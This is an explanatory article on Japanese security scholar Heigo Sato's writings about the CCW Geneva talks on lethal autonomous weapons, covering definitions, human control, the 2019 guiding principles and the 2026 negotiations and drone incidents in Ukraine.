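# Heigo Sato on the Geneva talks about lethal autonomous weapons

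## Heigo Sato and the Geneva talks

Heigo Sato (佐藤丙午) is a Japanese scholar of international security at Takushoku University in Tokyo. He has followed, and at least twice attended, the intergovernmental talks in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which are weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), made up of the treaty's member states, has conducted them since 2017. The states have not agreed on a binding definition of LAWS. Sato came to the subject from arms control and export control, not from humanitarian law or robotics, and has spoken about it mostly in Japanese, to audiences who did not attend the talks.

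### Career and part in the talks

According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's profile *Heigo Sato*, he received a doctorate in political science from Hitotsubashi University in 1999, worked at the National Institute for Defense Studies, and joined Takushoku University in 2006. His early subject was export control, the licensing governments use to keep weapons and sensitive technology from the wrong buyers. In September 2005, while still at the defence institute, he spoke on American export control policy at the first research conference of a Japanese learned society for security trade control (日本安全保障貿易学会). His outline of the talk is *アメリカの安全保障政策と輸出管理* (2005). He later spoke to the same society about autonomous weapons three times.

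His entry in KAKEN, the national database of research grants (*佐藤 丙午*), lists technology transfer, arms control and conventional weapons among its keywords. From 2017 to 2019 he led a project on how scientific and technological innovation affects international security. Since then he has joined other scholars' projects on export control, nuclear disarmament and emerging technology. LAWS is one of several interests, and probably not the largest, since only one publication in the entry has "killer robots" in its title.

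Sato does not campaign against the arms industry. His *防衛装備移転の制度と政策* (2023), a set of slides on transferring Japanese defence equipment abroad, places the country's old arms-export ban under the words "the curse of 'pacifism'". He writes that exports can strengthen the defence industry under some conditions but are not strictly necessary for it, and that they deepen ties with the recipient country, though other means could do that too. He attributes some of the confusion in the debate to people mixing up ends and means.

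The evidence for Sato's part in the Geneva meetings comes from *International Regulation of “Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems” (LAWS)* (Akimoto, 2019), a study of Japanese policy. Akimoto writes that Sato attended the first informal meeting in May 2014 "as an expert on arms control and disarmament", with Japan's disarmament ambassador, Toshio Sano, and officials of the foreign, defence and economy ministries. In April 2018 he attended the GGE's second session with Sano's successor, Nobushige Takamizawa. His attendance with these officials places him close to the government, but Akimoto attributes no statement in Geneva to him and mentions no advisory post.

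He was also co-representative of Japan's Arms and Civil Society Research Forum when it held a public debriefing at Takushoku on 19 September 2019. The forum's announcement, *Joint Debriefing Session on the CCW-LAWS GGE and the ATT-CSP5* (2019), lists Sato as a presenter on a programme covering that year's LAWS talks and the latest conference on the Arms Trade Treaty. The commentator was Koji Sugihara, who heads a network opposed to Japanese arms exports. Judging by the 2023 slides, the two men very likely disagreed on some points.

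### What he has written and said about LAWS

His texts on the subject run from 2014 to 2019, and they differ a good deal in how much weight they can bear.

- On 22 March 2014, two months before the first Geneva meeting, he spoke to the security-trade society. The outline, Sato's *無人自動兵器の拡散と戦争の変化* (2014), concerns the spread of unmanned autonomous weapons. He starts from the SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry robot, and asks how far human judgement should remain in the decision to attack.
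- On 12 September 2015 he returned to the same society with Sato's *無人化技術* (2015), an outline on unmanned technology. By then he had two Geneva meetings to report on, and he closed with a question for export controllers: arms race or non-proliferation?
- In 2017 he published "LAWS (Lethal Autonomous Weapon System) at CCW", an eleven-page article in the *Journal of World Affairs*. Akimoto cites one point from it.
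- On 5 June 2018 he addressed AI researchers and the general public at a session that appears in the conference programme as the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence's *AIに関わる安全保障技術をめぐる世界の潮流* (2018). The society's ethics committee published a report of the session the next month.
- On 9 March 2019 he spoke to the security-trade society once more, at Doshisha University. LAWS takes up one part of the outline, Sato's *人工知能の安全保障上の可能性と情報の管理について* (2019); the rest deals with AI in defence policy and with the control of data and algorithms. An article with the same title followed in May in the journal of CISTEC, a Japanese export-control information centre.
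- Also in 2019 he wrote six pages on "killer robots", innovation and ethics for the foreign-policy journal *Gaiko*.

The three outlines consist of headings and short notes. A line such as "the definition of control" shows that Sato raised the question on the day, but not how he answered it. The 2018 report is much fuller and includes his argument that AI is an "enabler" of existing weapons, but its wording is the society's.

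The 2014 outline is a partial exception, because Sato draws conclusions in its last part. He sorts weapons by how widely they have spread and how destructive they are. In his scheme, the spread of a weapon determines the instrument, with international treaties or codes of conduct for widespread weapons and a control regime for those that few possess. Destructiveness determines the goal. For very destructive weapons, such as nuclear arms, the goal is to preserve the gap between those who have them and those who do not. For less destructive weapons, it is transparency, so that states that already own them do not build up further. Unmanned weapons, he writes, are widespread and for now not very destructive, so states should aim at international rules on their development and deployment.

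Sato drew that conclusion about unmanned weapons in general, including remotely piloted drones. He noted only that autonomous weapons had not yet appeared, so any debate on controlling them would depend on estimates of their potential. He also mentioned both treaties and codes of conduct, without choosing between binding and non-binding rules.

Akimoto takes a more sceptical point from the 2017 article. Sato observed that banning the development of a military technology puts a state at a political and military disadvantage, because it may need that technology later. Akimoto then applies this to fully autonomous weapons, though it is unclear whether that step is Sato's or his own. Either way, the article is compatible with Sato's 2014 text, since it describes an incentive that makes governments reluctant to pursue the goal he recommended then.

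### How the CCW works

The CCW is what SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, calls an umbrella treaty. The main text, which states adopted in 1980 and which took effect in 1983, deals with procedure and other general matters. The actual prohibitions and restrictions are in separate protocols, each for one kind of weapon, and the members can add new ones. There are five so far:

- Protocol I, on weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect
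- Protocol II, on mines and booby traps
- Protocol III, on incendiary weapons
- Protocol IV, on blinding lasers
- Protocol V, on explosive remnants of war

Supporters of a ban on LAWS can cite Protocol IV as a precedent. As Akimoto points out, states outlawed blinding lasers before any army had deployed them on a battlefield, so in principle they could do the same for autonomous weapons with a sixth protocol. Kuniko Inoguchi, a member of Japan's governing party and a former disarmament ambassador, proposed such a protocol in parliament in December 2017. But the precedent is weaker than it looks, because a blinding laser is fairly easy to define, whereas the delegates in Geneva were still arguing over which weapons the term LAWS covers.

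The larger obstacle is the CCW's consensus rule, which lets a single state block a decision by objecting. Kentaro Minami, a Foreign Ministry official who worked on the talks, explained the rule to the AI researchers in June 2018, in a session that the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (2018) reported. The GGE must also adopt its own reports by consensus. Akimoto concludes that if the United States, Russia or another state developing lethal autonomous weapons blocked a new protocol, the others could not create it within the CCW.

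The same rule makes the forum attractive, because a state that can block any decision it dislikes risks little by taking part. The forum had 125 member states at the end of 2017, including the main military powers. Willing states could draw up a treaty elsewhere without facing a veto, but those powers would probably not join it.

### From the 2012 campaign to the first GGE session

Robot weapons were a topic for specialists until about 2012. Minami dated the first public warning to 2009 and attributed it to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a non-governmental group. The international lawyer Seigo Iwamoto's study of the early moves towards regulation, *致死性自律型ロボット (LARs) の国際法規制をめぐる新動向* (2014), begins with an August 2010 report by Philip Alston, a United Nations special rapporteur on unlawful killings.

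On 19 November 2012, Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a ban on weapons that could choose and attack targets without human intervention. Human Rights Watch thought such weapons might be 20 to 30 years away. Two days later, the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. In 2013, several organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and Christof Heyns, Alston's successor, asked states to declare national moratoria on what he called lethal autonomous robotics.

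Heyns reported to the UN Human Rights Council, where the first official international discussion took place. In November 2013 the CCW states took the subject into their own programme. According to the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence's account, Minami attributed the move to critics' fear that a human rights body would give too little weight to security. From then on, the question was about weapons and the law of war, in a forum where defence ministries were comfortable and every government had a veto.

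Three informal meetings, limited to exchanging views, followed in May 2014, April 2015 and April 2016, the first under a French chair and the other two under a German one. In his 2015 outline, Sato recorded that the second meeting separated LAWS from drones, and that states opposed to a ban now said so openly. Alongside this he noted the problem of the technology gap, presumably meaning that states that lead in the field see a ban differently from those that lag behind. Outside the meetings, more than 1,000 researchers and business leaders signed an open letter for a ban in July 2015. Sato remarked that it was Stephen Hawking's signature that caught the attention of the world's media.

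By the CCW's 2016 Review Conference, which members hold every five years, the campaigners wanted more formal talks. AAR Japan (2017), an aid organisation on the campaign's steering committee, described the main issue there as whether states would agree to set up a GGE for the following year, which they did. Iwamoto's *特定通常兵器条約（CCW）締約国会議における自律型致死兵器システム（LAWS）規制議論の動向* (2023) treats this as a step up from the informal meetings, and it was, because a GGE can negotiate a report and recommend further steps to the member states.

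The group first met on 13 November 2017 and recommended that its work continue. Later that month the CCW's annual meeting agreed to two sessions in 2018, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities* (2018). Progress was slow, even for disarmament talks. When Sato and Minami spoke to the AI researchers in June 2018, the GGE had met for about ten working days in all, and delegates had set aside the question of definition because they expected it to take up the time needed for everything else.

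### Japan's official position

Japan's position has changed little since the talks began. In a submission to the United Nations, Japan (2024) repeated that it does not intend to develop lethal autonomous weapons that operate completely without human involvement. It sees military value in autonomous functions under human command because they can reduce errors and save manpower. It wants the talks to stay in the CCW because it believes rules will work only if the technologically advanced states help make them. It also warns that rules aimed at a technology rather than at weapon systems could hold back civilian research. It says the talks need to produce "not legal bindingness, but rather effective rules". Japan's *Working paper* (2025), for the CCW's annual meeting, renews the call for effective rules under the convention and for a balance between security and humanitarian concerns. In September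 2026, Ambassador Tomiko Ichikawa was still asking for rules "that can command consensus" (*Statement delivered by Ambassador ICHIKAWA Tomiko*, 2026).

Sato's place in the Japanese delegation does not by itself make any of this his view. His views are easiest to confuse with the government's in the 2018 session, because he and Minami spoke one after the other and a single report covers both. Sato spoke about what AI does for armed forces. Minami, who was presenting his ministry's work, described the CCW, listed the disputed issues and argued for keeping the talks there. Sato's 2017 remark about national interest would fit easily into a ministry brief, but his 2014 call for rules on development and deployment would fit less well. His three outlines do not cover whether the rules should be legally binding, which is the point that divides Japan from the supporters of a treaty.

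## What counts as an autonomous weapon

In his June 2018 talk to AI researchers, Sato approached the definition of autonomous weapons indirectly, by asking what AI does for an army. According to the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence's report, he thought people should understand AI as an "enabler", a technology that makes existing weapon systems faster and more accurate, from logistics to battlefield management. He told the researchers that it would not lead to a robot killer like the one in the *Terminator* films.

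In his 2014 outline, Sato had already compared ordinary weapons with Skynet, the computer system that wages war on humanity in the *Terminator* films. In that section he asked whether people should leave the decision to attack to a system on board a front-line weapon. By 2018 he was looking beyond that one decision to the whole sequence of steps that leads to an attack, and he thought AI could play a part in any of them.

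### The targeting cycle

Sato took the sequence from NATO, which calls it the targeting cycle. Forces find a possible target, fix its position, track it, target it (roughly, decide how to deal with it), engage it, and assess the result. Sato's version also had "select", in brackets, between "target" and "engage", and most definitions of LAWS now depend on that word.

Sato said that fast computing improves every stage of an attack, but that the stages need different technologies. As examples, he said that finding a target requires software that detects and recognises things, and that assessing a strike requires software that evaluates the earlier judgement and recommends whether to attack again. The stages in between also need different technologies, since following a moving vehicle is a different problem from steering a missile into it. Sato told the researchers that systems that find and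 fix targets at high speed were already in use.

By 2015, Sato was already breaking the problem into parts. His outline that year listed perception, navigation and mapping, motor control, and tactical and strategic decisions as the components of autonomy, and attributed the list to the computer scientist Stuart Russell. All but the last are ordinary problems in civilian robotics. This makes it difficult to ban a class of objects, because none of the parts is a weapon until somebody connects it to one. Kawaguchi argued similarly in *今後の軍事科学技術の進展と軍備管理等に係る一考察*, published in a Japanese defence-institute bulletin, that civilian industry wants the component technologies of LAWS anyway, so the risk of diversion to weapons will remain. Kawaguchi proposed a shared definition and several layers of restriction, agreed among states, companies and research institutes.

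### Three things armies want from AI

Sato then described three improvements that armed forces were looking for.

One was help with processing large amounts of data. Sato's example was Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used AI on images and sound recordings to support combat operations. It was in the news because more than 3,000 Google employees had asked their chief executive that April to pull the company out. Sato considered Maven closer to intelligence work than to military action. He argued that nobody can go through that much material by hand and that, apart from the source of the data, the processing is no different from what businesses do every day.

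That is a fair description of the software but a less convincing one of its use. In Sato's own cycle, an attack begins with finding the target. Noah Sylvia, a specialist in military AI at the British defence institute RUSI, says in RUSI's *AI and the Military* that AI will change warfare if armies use it to support decisions such as the choice of targets. Still, a system like Maven is not a LAWS on any of the definitions discussed below, as long as a person chooses the target and orders the strike. Rules on LAWS would therefore not apply to a good deal of military AI.

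The second improvement was speed. Sato thought wars were becoming short and decisive, which makes striking first more important. He asked whether people could keep meaningful control at each stage of such a fast cycle. The third improvement was in handling complex systems. Ideally a person would steer each machine separately, but unmanned weapons operate far out of sight, and groups of drones have to communicate with each other without waiting for an operator.

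He also mentioned doubts that an algorithm could adapt to a changed environment as well as an army requires. Some people also argued that armed forces would refuse a weapon that might stray from its political purpose, since war is a means to a political end. This argument looks weaker after the events in Ukraine described below.

### Iron Dome and the return strike

The hardest case in Sato's talk was automated defence, which he raised when discussing speed. Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets, has radars, a control centre and launchers placed around cities. Sato said it detects and intercepts attacks automatically. He considered this unavoidable because defenders cannot know when an attack will come or what form it will take, and a machine reacts faster than a person. He also mentioned another kind of defence, which detects a hostile signal and automatically strikes the enemy site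 it came from. He noted that the talks had not settled whether automated defences like these were LAWS.

A broad definition would cover every weapon that, once switched on, selects and attacks targets with no further human decision. That would clearly include the return-strike system, and also Iron Dome, at least whenever it fires without a crew member approving the shot. A ban on all these weapons would take away a city's protection against rockets, which no government with such a system is likely to accept. Supporters of a broad definition therefore need either an exemption for some defences or rules that restrict how armies use these weapons without banning them all.

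A narrow definition, which covers only weapons wholly outside human control, would probably exclude both systems, because a crew decides where to put them, turns them on and can presumably turn them off. The exclusion seems sensible for Iron Dome, whose targets are rockets in flight, but is harder to defend for the return strike, which can kill people at a site that nobody on the firing side has looked at.

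Exempting defensive weapons, another option discussed in 2018, would not help much either, because the return strike is defensive in purpose but lands on the enemy's territory. A government could also say that such systems are automatic, not autonomous. Ueno (2019) uses that distinction in *ロボット兵器の自律性に関する一考察*, describing robotic weapons as moving from automation to autonomy as AI is added. But the distinction concerns how the machine works internally, and it makes no difference to the people at the site whether the program that targeted them was simple or sophisticated.

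### Why the experts put the definition aside

In 2015 Sato recorded a distinction between drones and LAWS, which was fairly easy to draw. Directly below it in his outline, he noted the relation between humans and the "loop" of command. He did not explain the connection, but presumably it is that a drone is unmanned while its remote pilot still chooses the target. A Japanese naval staff college paper, Kaneko (2024), *LAWS(自律型致死兵器)のCCW(特定通常兵器禁止制限条約)における規制に関する結論の可能性について*, separates autonomous weapons from merely unmanned ones in the same way. If Sato is right about enablers, though, the distinction depends on software, and an update can turn the same drone into an autonomous weapon.

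Beyond that, the delegates agreed on little, so they had put off the definition and turned to other matters. According to Minami, part of the difficulty was that people generally regarded LAWS as weapons that did not yet exist. Delegates therefore could not examine one and describe it.

The other matters partly overlapped with the question of definition. Minami's list of open issues included whether to regulate semi-autonomous weapons as well as fully autonomous ones, whether to include defences, and at which point in the targeting cycle a person must be involved. A government that has answered those three questions has more or less written a definition. In *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?*, Wyatt counts the lack of a definition among the major stumbling blocks to any international response, whether regulation or a ban. Kurosaki, of Japan's National Defense Academy, mentions the view that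 it is premature to discuss regulating weapons without a common understanding of what they are. The lack of a definition is therefore useful to states that do not want rules.

The international lawyer Yasuhito Fukui notes in *自立型致死性兵器システム(LAWS)を巡る国際的規制の現状と課題* that the group's 2018 report still had a section on the "characteristics" of the weapons, a word that commits states to less than "definition" does. Fukui closes with the phrase "LAWS as an enabler". Sato had also used the term "enabler", but for AI rather than for the weapons.

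### The definitions on offer

Several wordings were in circulation by the time the group returned to the question:

- The United States defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator. The definition belongs to Directive 3000.09, which Sato listed in 2015.
- The International Committee of the Red Cross, in Kaneko's rendering, speaks of weapons with autonomy in their critical functions, which can carry out the process of selecting, tracking and attacking a target without human intervention.
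- Japan's pledge covers only weapons that operate "completely" without human involvement. Kurosaki's description of LAWS is similar: they select targets and decide to attack independently of human will.

The American and Red Cross wordings are both broad and describe much the same machines, although the United States and the Red Cross want different things done about them. Japan's wording illustrates the narrow usage, though it is not a formal definition. Its scope depends on how strictly one reads "completely". Because someone always builds the weapon and sends it out, a strict reading might exclude every weapon.

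By 2024 the group's chair was circulating a "rolling text", a draft of possible rules that he revised from session to session. The British campaign group Article 36 (2024) reproduced the July version, whose characterization, much like the American one, starts from a weapon that can select and engage a target "after activation". That same month, the UN Secretary-General's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (United Nations, 2024) still summarised the various definitions that governments had sent in.

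The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), is more elaborate. It defines a LAWS as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The text adds that a weapon still counts if an operator has set the parameters of its targets, or if someone uses it only to injure people or to damage objects. States may change the wording later and may exclude certain types of system.

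This definition is broad when applied to Sato's cases. It covers Iron Dome, because the crew is only setting parameters when it tells the system what a dangerous rocket looks like, and a weapon that destroys only objects still qualifies. Iron Dome's best chance of exemption is that the draft allows for excluding certain types of weapon, though it doesn't name any. The same is true of the return strike.

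The dispute then moved to how precisely a person must choose a target for a weapon not to count as a LAWS. The transcript in United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows that delegates spent the morning of 1 September 2026 on this question. By then the draft exempted cases where the people responsible for an attack determine the specific target or group of targets. Norway understood this to cover one identified vehicle or a convoy moving down a particular road, but not "enemy vehicles" in general or three named combatants in different parts of the battlefield. On that reading, a commander who aims a missile at a known radar station is not using a LAWS, but one who sets it to hit whichever radar switches on next probably is.

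The chair had proposed that the commander must also determine the moment of engagement. Israel objected that a person who has picked the target has already made the critical judgement. China pointed out that armies have had passively triggered weapons since the First World War, and that nobody can know in advance when one will go off. It gave no examples, but a mine is the obvious one. China warned that the extra condition would make a large number of non-autonomous weapons count as LAWS. Japan thought the moment might be technically impossible to determine and preferred an American phrase, "timing of attack".

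Governments also argued about adding the words "with lethal force". Belgium feared that this could exclude cyber weapons and less-than-lethal ones. Japan was content with the addition because, in its reading, the phrase excluded nothing when combined with the clarification on non-lethal use.

Three days later the group adopted its report. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an agency story, described it as a text defining the weapons, agreed by nearly 130 countries. A post on the European Journal of International Law's blog, EJIL: Talk!, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), questioned in its headline whether this was "consensus without agreement". That doubt is reasonable, given the exchange over lethal force. The states now have a common description, which they lacked in 2018, but it does not bind them, and they may well disagree about what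 it covers.

### Objects and functions

Sato's argument that AI is an enabler explains much of this difficulty. Unlike a blinding laser, AI in the targeting cycle is a collection of techniques, most of them civilian, that armies add to weapons they already own. A ban on "AI weapons" would either cover far too much or depend on a list of techniques that engineers would soon make obsolete.

Critics can accept all of that and still want a treaty, because rules can address what a weapon does rather than the technology in it. Human Rights Watch (2019) called for obligations covering systems that select and engage targets, whatever technology they use. At the 2026 talks, according to another United Nations transcript, Nigeria praised the chair's characterization as functional and technologically neutral. Such rules would not apply to image-recognition software until someone connected it to a weapon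 that fires on its own.

A functional rule of this kind avoids the weakness Sato identifies in a ban on objects. The December 2025 wording also fits his description of AI, since it treats the components as harmless by themselves and applies only to the combination. But such a rule doesn't make the boundary obvious, because it depends on what it means to select a target, which was the question in dispute in the argument over convoys and named combatants.

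The premise that these weapons do not exist no longer holds. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut in 2024, probably the first such deaths. According to the drones' Ukrainian maker, people selected the area and AI identified the targets. On 6 July 2026, Russian drones flew into Zaporizhzhia outside their operators' control. According to *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026), their developers had trained them to attack fuel canisters, some of which were near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its path and killed three civilians who were running for shelter.

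As Sato predicted, the autonomous weapons that killed people were drones with new software, nothing like the robot in the film. The important change was that no operator could confirm the target or call off the attack. "Faster and more accurate" is a poor description of what the software added, partly because the Zaporizhzhia drone was not accurate.

The case also shows why the choice of definition matters. Under the December 2025 wording, the drone is a LAWS, because choosing fuel canisters as a type of target only sets the parameters. Under a narrow definition, the answer depends on which stage of the drone's use is considered. The drone was wholly outside human control after launch, but people had trained it, chosen what it should attack and sent it towards the city. A government that wanted to keep such weapons could call that human involvement.

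## Human control and the eleven guiding principles of 2019

In 2018, Sato asked whether people could keep "meaningful human control" at every stage of a faster attack. The British group Article 36 had introduced the phrase into the debate in 2013. It includes the word "meaningful" because a person can take part in every stage and still control very little. An operator who has two seconds to approve a target that software has already marked will usually approve it. Researchers call the habit of accepting a machine's output without checking it automation bias, and a faster attack leaves the operator less time to check.

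The "loop" of command that Sato had noted in 2015 gives a rough scale of human control. A person in the loop approves each strike, a person on the loop watches and can stop one, and a person out of the loop can do neither. The scale describes only the moment of the strike, but Sato was asking about the whole targeting cycle. The difficulty starts earlier in that cycle, because a person who approves a strike may have no way of checking how software found and identified the target.

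Minami, speaking after Sato, thought governments agreed that human involvement was essential, since a fully autonomous weapon could hardly guarantee compliance with the law. According to the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, he added that opinion was divided on whether a final decision by a human is enough to say that the robot has no power over life and death.

### Design and operation

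Sato's March 2019 outline returns briefly to human control. It includes the notes "on 'human control'" and "the definition of control" near a heading on the GGE's 2018 conclusions, and "objects of control: 'design' and 'operation'" further down, under "LAWS and artificial intelligence".

In the last note, Sato may have meant that people control a weapon partly by how they design it and partly by how they operate it, or that governments should regulate both design and operation. The second meaning is possible because his word for control, *kanri* (管理), also appears in the Japanese terms for arms control and export control, and he was speaking to export controllers. The first is a little more likely, given the notes on human control just above.

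One example is a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until its sensors find a target and then dives into it. Suppose an officer sets it to attack tanks in an area five kilometres by five for thirty minutes.

By then, engineers have already exercised much of the control through choices that the officer cannot change in the field. They chose the images that trained the software and set how close a match must be before the weapon attacks. They can get this wrong in ways that nobody notices. Oh Se-jin (2026), in *'인간 통제' 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나*, an article in the Korean weekly *Hankyoreh 21*, gives the example of a weapon that has learned to attack army trucks covered in snow and then attacks a civilian truck under a white sheet. The engineers also decided whether the munition has a radio link, whether it can alter its own search area, and what happens to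 it when the thirty minutes are up.

At launch, the officer judges whether tanks in that square are likely to be the enemy's, whether civilians are nearby, and whether the expected harm to them would be excessive. These judgments are forecasts, and they are more reliable when the area is smaller and the time is shorter.

Once the weapon is in flight, a person can make decisions about the attack only if there is a link between the weapon and an operator. The operator may then be able to call off the attack or, if there is time, approve the dive itself.

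The standards on offer in Geneva treat this munition quite differently:

- If control at every stage were the rule, only the version in which an operator approves the dive would have a chance of passing. That version would fall outside most definitions of LAWS anyway.
- The United States has long preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a formula from its Directive 3000.09. Decisions at design and launch could satisfy it, because the appropriate level in flight might be none.
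- The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS asks for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. They should also ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself. Because of that "and/or", a munition with no radio link can pass if it destroys itself after thirty minutes.
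- The International Committee of the Red Cross wants two further limits, which it set out in ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It would ban autonomous weapons that target people, and allow the rest to attack only things that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. The munition passes when set for tanks. It fails when set for any vehicle carrying troops, because a civilian bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be an ordinary bus again by the time of the strike.
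- Russia accepts that human control is important but wants each state to choose its forms and methods, as its delegate explained in September 2026 at a preparatory meeting for the Review Conference (the transcript is United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). Any version of the munition could pass.

Only the first of these standards necessarily requires a person to do anything after launch. Governments have mostly dealt with the problem of speed by moving human control earlier. That is reasonable up to a point, since a careful decision at launch may protect civilians better than a hurried veto. But the decision becomes more outdated the longer the weapon flies, because a bus, for example, can drive into the square after the officer has checked it.

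### From ten principles to eleven

The 2018 conclusions that Sato listed come from the report the GGE adopted that August. Fukui's slides list its five parts: possible guiding principles, the characteristics of the weapons, the human element in the use of lethal force, possible military applications of the technology, and options for dealing with the risks. Delegates that year also used a chart of the points at which people can influence a weapon. It ran from political direction before development, through research, testing, deployment and command, to use, aborting an attack and assessment afterwards. Sato's "design" and "operation" look like a short version of this chart, though he does not mention it.

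There were ten principles in 2018. The group added one in August 2019, and the CCW states adopted all eleven that November. In their official order, and in shortened form, they are:

1. International humanitarian law applies fully to all weapon systems, including LAWS.
2. Humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines. This applies across a weapon's whole life cycle.
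3. Human-machine interaction, which may take various forms and come at various stages of the life cycle, should ensure that the use of these weapons complies with international law. Its quality and extent depend on factors such as the operational context and the capabilities of the weapon.
4. States must ensure accountability for developing, deploying and using new weapons, including through a responsible chain of human command and control.
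5. When states study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, they must determine whether international law would prohibit its use.
6. Those who develop or acquire such weapons should consider physical security, protection against hacking, and the risk that terrorists or other states obtain them.
7. Risk assessment and mitigation should be part of design, development, testing and deployment.
8. States should consider how the technology could help them comply with the law.
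9. Policymakers should not anthropomorphise the technology.
10. Measures under the CCW should not hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology.
11. The CCW is an appropriate framework for the issue, because it seeks a balance between military necessity and humanitarian concerns.

The third principle was the one added in 2019. It is the only one that deals directly with what people must do while a weapon is in use, but it refers to "interaction" rather than "control", a word that appears only once in the eleven principles, in the phrase about the chain of command. "Interaction" commits a government to less, because it covers both an engineer training the target recogniser and an officer pressing the launch button.

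No government that accepted the principles can argue that the law of war has a gap for autonomous weapons, or that the machine was to blame. But the second principle does not specify who is responsible. In 2018 Minami listed candidates including the organisation that used the weapon, the commander, the operator and the manufacturer, and all of them remained candidates after 2019.

The principles also leave open the amount of control, because the third makes it depend on context, and the timing, because "various stages" could mean design alone. The loitering munition without a radio link is compatible with all eleven if its makers tested it properly and the officer used it lawfully. The principles have no legal force of their own. Where they use "must", they mostly repeat duties that states already have, and those duties differ between states. On the last day of the 2026 talks, according to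 a United Nations transcript, Türkiye insisted that it would carry out legal reviews of new weapons only under its own obligations, since it has not joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that requires them.

Kaneko counts the eleven principles among the achievements of the talks. That seems fair, since Russia and the United States both have a veto in the forum, though the vagueness of the third principle surely made agreement easier.

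Sato's view of the finished list is uncertain. His outline is from March 2019, so its notes on human control can refer only to the ten principles of 2018. He very probably discussed the new principle when he presented at the public debriefing at Takushoku, four weeks after the August session, but the announcement lists only the programme. Of the older principles, the ninth resembles Sato's warning in June 2018 against imagining a *Terminator*, and the tenth matches the Japanese government's concern about civilian research, which Minami presented that month.

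### Would armies refuse such weapons?

The vagueness of the principles would matter less if armies rejected weapons they could not control. In 2018 Sato relayed the argument that armed forces would refuse a weapon liable to stray from a war's political purpose. The argument makes some sense, because a munition that hits a neutral ship or its own side's trucks can widen a war or lose an ally, and officers dislike equipment that behaves unpredictably.

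The reports from Ukraine in September 2026 are a test of the guiding principles. On 7 September Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council that he was shocked by reports that fully autonomous Russian drones had killed three people in Ukraine the month before. He said Ukraine had allegedly also tested such weapons in combat, and he called for an urgent ban on weapons that can kill without human involvement. AFP (2026), in *ウクライナに「殺人ロボット」投入報告、国連人権トップが規制求める*, reported the speech and summarised an August *New York Times* article about the Zaporizhzhia strike of 6 July. According to the newspaper, operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, where it selected what appeared to be a propane tank with nobody steering it.

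Türk's "last month" does not fit a strike in July. He probably meant the three deaths in Zaporizhzhia and was going by the date of the article. He was relaying reports, not findings from his own office's investigation, so the details depend on the *New York Times*. The allegation against Ukraine has much less support in this account, although the drone maker's description of the 2024 attack near Bakhmut suggests the same thing.

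If the newspaper is right, at least one army has accepted a weapon of this kind, and the argument fails as a general prediction. But the weapon may still serve the Russian army's purposes. People chose the petrol station, and if the aim was to destroy fuel in a Ukrainian city, a drone that attacks a tank there is doing roughly what the army wanted. The commander need not see the deaths of three bystanders as a departure from that aim. The argument was about the army's purposes, which may include very little concern for civilians on the other side.

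Armies also have a strong reason to take the risk. Jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, so a drone that depends on a pilot may never reach its target. The argument is more convincing for the automatic return strike that Sato described in 2018, where a single false signal could start a war, but it gives little protection against cheap drones in a war already under way.

Sato may have moved on from it by 2019. Elsewhere in that year's outline, he contrasted the "possibilities" of military AI with its "reliability" and listed how to use unreliable AI as a topic. The topic is only a heading, but it suggests that he expected some users to adopt such systems anyway.

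### What happened to the wording in 2026

One of the main disputes at the final GGE session, held from 31 August to 4 September 2026, was whether to require reliability at all. The wording on human control had already become weaker by then. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the November 2024 draft included a prohibition on LAWS that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement. The December 2025 version replaced this with a statement that such judgement and control "is needed" and that states "should" ensure it through a list of measures.

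Oh compared the draft of June 2026 with the report that the group adopted in September, and found that many safeguards had disappeared. Five of those on Oh's list were already in the December 2025 draft, in much the same terms:

- a ban on using LAWS if nobody can anticipate and limit their effects in an attack, as humanitarian law requires
- a commitment not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer LAWS that cannot comply with that law
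- a rule that the system must not significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention
- a review of any modification that affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets
- a limit on the number of attacks a weapon can carry out by itself

The sixth was a requirement that states be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain how the weapon works. Those terms do not appear in the December draft, so the chair must have added or restored them in the first half of 2026. By July they were in paragraph 39(c) of the draft report, which the ICRC wanted to keep. Their removal is the best documented of the changes, since Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also lists it.

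It is less clear what happened to the rule on mission parameters. On the last day, before the group adopted the report, Türkiye stated its understanding that paragraph 36(d) did not rule out autonomous functions within "mission parameters previously authorized by a human being". Some such rule was evidently still in the text that afternoon. Either delegates removed it in the evening, or a weaker version survived that Oh did not consider the same safeguard.

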